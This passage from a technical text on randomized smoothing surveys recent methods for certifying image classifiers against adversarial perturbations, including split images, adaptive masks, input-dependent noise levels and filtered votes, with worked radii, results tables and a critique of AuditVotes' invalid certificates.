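Xia and colleagues keep all the pixels but split them between two smaller images. They divide the picture into blocks of 2 × 2 pixels and send fixed positions in each block to one sub-image and the rest to the other. Each sub-image has its own base classifier and its own noise. For each class, the method adds the probabilities from the two smoothed votes and returns the class with the highest total. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of class A for the two sub-images, the certified radius is

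R = (σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

The proof starts from how far the attacker must perturb each sub-image to change its vote. To bring the total for A down to the total for another class, the attacker has to perturb the two sub-images by lengths that add up to at least σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)). Because the sub-images share no pixels, the length of the whole perturbation is the square root of the sum of the two squared lengths. This is smallest when the two lengths are equal, which gives the factor 1/√2.

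When p₁ and p₂ are both 0.99 and σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.82, or √2 times the 0.58 from ordinary smoothing. But each base classifier now sees only half of the pixel values. Suppose a linear classifier has p_A = 0.99 on the full image and its evidence is spread evenly over the two halves. Each half then gives a probability of only 0.95, and the radius is again 0.58. So splitting helps only if the base classifiers do better than 0.95 on the halves.

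That may well happen, since neighbouring pixels are similar and networks are not linear. Xia and colleagues report substantial improvements in accuracy and certified radius on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But they state that their upper bound falls as 1/√m + 1/√n, where m and n are the numbers of values in the two sub-images. With equal halves this is 2√2/√d, the same rate as before. The L∞ radius still carries the factor 1/√d, though the L2 radius was never really shrinking with d.

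### A mask chosen from a noisy first look

*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) has the classifier select the pixels that matter in each image. The first stage of its L∞ method produces a mask from a very noisy copy of the image, and the second processes another noisy copy in which the mask has suppressed the irrelevant parts.

The guarantee has to cover both stages, because a perturbation could also change the mask. For Gaussian noise there is a simple rule, which comes from differential privacy: square the length of the perturbation at each stage, measured in units of that stage's σ, and add the squares. If the mask keeps at most m values, class A keeps its majority under an L∞ limit of r as long as

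r²(d/σ₁² + m/σ₂²) < Φ⁻¹(p_A)².

Suppose the first stage has σ₁ = 1.0, the second has σ₂ = 0.25, and the mask keeps a tenth of an ImageNet image. If the whole procedure still returns class A 99% of the time, the L∞ radius is 0.95/255, which is two and a half times the 0.38/255 from one-stage smoothing at σ = 0.25. The method suits the bird species that differ only in their beaks, because a very noisy image can be enough to find a beak but not to identify the species.

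However, the first stage still covers all d values, and by itself it limits the radius in this example to 1.5/255. The factor of √d therefore remains, but it applies to the easier task of finding the relevant pixels, for which the classifier can tolerate more noise. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) point out in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that the method doesn't carry over to L2. There an attacker can put the entire perturbation into the pixels the mask keeps, so masking the others doesn't reduce its L2 norm.

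### Why σ cannot vary freely

A single noise level is a poor compromise for L2 as well. Images near a decision boundary need a small σ to get any certificate, while easy images could have a much larger radius with a large σ. Computing σ from each image could address this, but the attacker can then change σ too, and the proof of Theorem 1 compares two Gaussian distributions with the same σ.

Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) showed in *Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* that when the two noise levels differ, the worst-case region is a ball or the outside of a ball rather than a half-space. The shape changes because noise vectors at different levels have different lengths, and a classifier can tell them apart by length alone.

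In high dimensions, a tiny difference in σ can change the smoothed classifier's prediction. At σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, 99% of the noise vectors are longer than 96.58. A base classifier that returns A on those and B on the shorter ones therefore has p_A = 0.99. If σ drops to 0.2489, the typical length falls below 96.58 and B wins the vote, even though the image has not changed. As the number of dimensions d grows, the length indicates σ more precisely, so the permitted relative change in σ shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

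The theorem of Súkeník and colleagues gives a simple test. Let σ₀ be the noise level at the original image and σ₁ the lower level at a perturbed one, and let ρ = σ₁²/σ₀². The perturbed image can't be certified, however close it is, if

log ρ + 1 − ρ < 2 log(1 − p_A)/d.

The table gives the smallest ratio σ₁/σ₀ that passes this test. Their ImageNet figures are for images of 256 × 256 pixels.

| Images | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 |
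|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

These ratios are for a perturbation of almost zero length, and longer perturbations require σ₁ to be even closer to σ₀. For example, a CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.999 and a fixed σ of 0.5 has a certified radius of more than 1. Certifying a radius of 1 with a varying σ requires σ to stay well above 0.476 everywhere within that distance of the image.

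Larger images do not remove this restriction. They are further apart, which gives σ more distance over which to change, but they also use a higher σ, which tightens the restriction again. Súkeník and colleagues found that the permitted relative difference in σ between two random test images still goes to zero as 1/√d. They designed a slowly varying σ that respects these limits and tested it on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. It eased some of the problems of a fixed σ, but they say the design needs further improvement.

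### Certifying the noise level first

The penalty disappears if σ is the same at the original and perturbed images. Earlier methods arranged this by dividing the input space into balls, each with its own σ, and storing the balls as test images arrived. Predictions then depended on which images the system had seen before. Sun and colleagues get the same effect without storing anything. (They call their method Dual Randomized Smoothing, which is also the name that Xia and colleagues gave to splitting an image in two.)

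The method treats the choice of σ as a classification task, with a few permitted noise levels as the classes:

1. A first smoothed classifier, with its own fixed noise level, chooses σ for the image. CERTIFY gives a radius R_σ within which this choice cannot change.
2. A second smoothed classifier uses the chosen σ to predict the image's class. CERTIFY gives its radius R_c in the usual way.
3. The certified radius of the whole system is the smaller of R_σ and R_c.

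Within that radius, the attacker can't change σ, so Theorem 1 applies to the second classifier as usual, even if σ differs farther away. Each run of CERTIFY gets half of the permitted failure rate, so the total stays at 0.1%. To train the first classifier, Sun and colleagues certify each training image at every permitted σ, using only 100 votes, and train the network to favor the values that gave larger radii.

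On ImageNet they combined a diffusion denoiser with a large pretrained classifier, as Carlini and colleagues had done, and allowed σ to be 0.5 or 1.0. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, with 10,000 votes. Multiscale is an earlier method that tries several noise levels and uses the largest one that gives a certificate.

| Method | L2 radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
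| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Chosen σ, same classifier | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Chosen σ, fine-tuned | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |

Sun and colleagues report relative gains over Multiscale of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, or 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. At a radius of 2.0, Multiscale is ahead by 8.2 points.

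Without any fine-tuning, the classifier with a fixed σ = 0.5 has higher certified accuracy than the new method at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The new method certifies some images at 2.0, where σ = 0.5 certifies none, but it certifies fewer there than σ = 1.0 does. An image sent to σ = 0.5 can't be certified at 2.0 because that radius is above the sampling ceiling of 1.6. The new method is useful to someone who needs a single classifier for both small and large radii, but it doesn't raise the best accuracy at any radius in the table.

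The results on CIFAR-10 were similar. At a radius of 0.5, the fine-tuned system certified 45.3% of images, compared with 39.2% for Multiscale and 57.0% for a fixed σ of 0.25. Certifying an image took 22.6 seconds, against 14.1 for standard smoothing.

The second classifier can be a different network at each noise level. Sun and colleagues also use the first stage to send each image to one of several specialised networks. Replacing these with stronger ones improved the combined system.

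Certifying σ removes the extra penalty that Súkeník and colleagues found, but the older √d penalty remains. R_σ and R_c are both ordinary L2 radii from Gaussian smoothing, so the L∞ radius is still the smaller of the two divided by √d. The theorem of Yang and colleagues already allowed the noise to vary from one input to the next, so there was no reason to expect a better rate.

### Restricting the noisy copies

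Real images have pixel values between 0 and 1, but Gaussian noise often pushes values outside that range. A system might therefore discard noisy copies with out-of-range values, or on which the network is unsure, and count votes only among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, ask when the usual formula is still valid for such a vote.

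Moving the image also changes how many noisy copies the filter keeps, so the usual radius formula can't be applied to the kept copies alone. Suppose the filter discards 90 of every 100 noisy copies, and 9 of the remaining 10 are labelled A. The proof of Theorem 1 applies to the share of all noisy copies that are both kept and labelled A, which is only 9%. It does not apply to class A's 90% share of the counted votes, for which the formula would give a radius of 0.32 at σ = 0.25.

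Khilji and colleagues prove that the usual formula for the radius remains valid if the set of copies the filter keeps is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The cube of valid pixel values is convex, so a system may discard every copy outside it and calculate the radius from the vote shares among the remaining copies. Because the formula is unchanged, this theorem does not improve the L∞ rate.

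When a filter discards some noisy copies before the vote, the vote shares among the remaining copies do not in general guarantee any radius. In a one-dimensional example with σ = 1, the filter keeps only copies below −1 or above 1, and the network labels the two sides differently. At an input of −0.1, the left side gets 58% of the remaining votes, so the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the prediction changes at 0, a distance of 0.1.

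The full two-probability formula still gives a valid certificate, without any more runs of the network, if it uses each class's share of all the noisy copies instead of its share of the counted votes. In the example with 100 copies, these shares are 0.09 and 0.01, which give a radius of 0.12. Khilji and colleagues prove that no larger radius follows from those two shares alone. If the kept copies provably never spread out too much in any direction, the Rényi divergence bound from *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* applies to the counted votes and can give a larger radius.

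They tested this second approach with a non-convex filter on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set in the style of CIFAR-10. At a radius of 0.2, the Rényi bound certified 892 correctly classified images, the shares of all copies certified 725, and smoothing without a filter certified 948.

Khilji and colleagues also examined AuditVotes, a published system that keeps a noisy copy only when the network's confidence is above 90%. It computes its certificates by putting the vote shares among the kept copies into the usual formula. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, this gives an apparent certified accuracy of 60.1% at a radius of 0.5. The valid calculation gives 32.0% for the same filtered classifier, below the 39.2% from ordinary smoothing. For 12 of a separate set of 128 images, they found a perturbation smaller than the claimed radius that changed the prediction.
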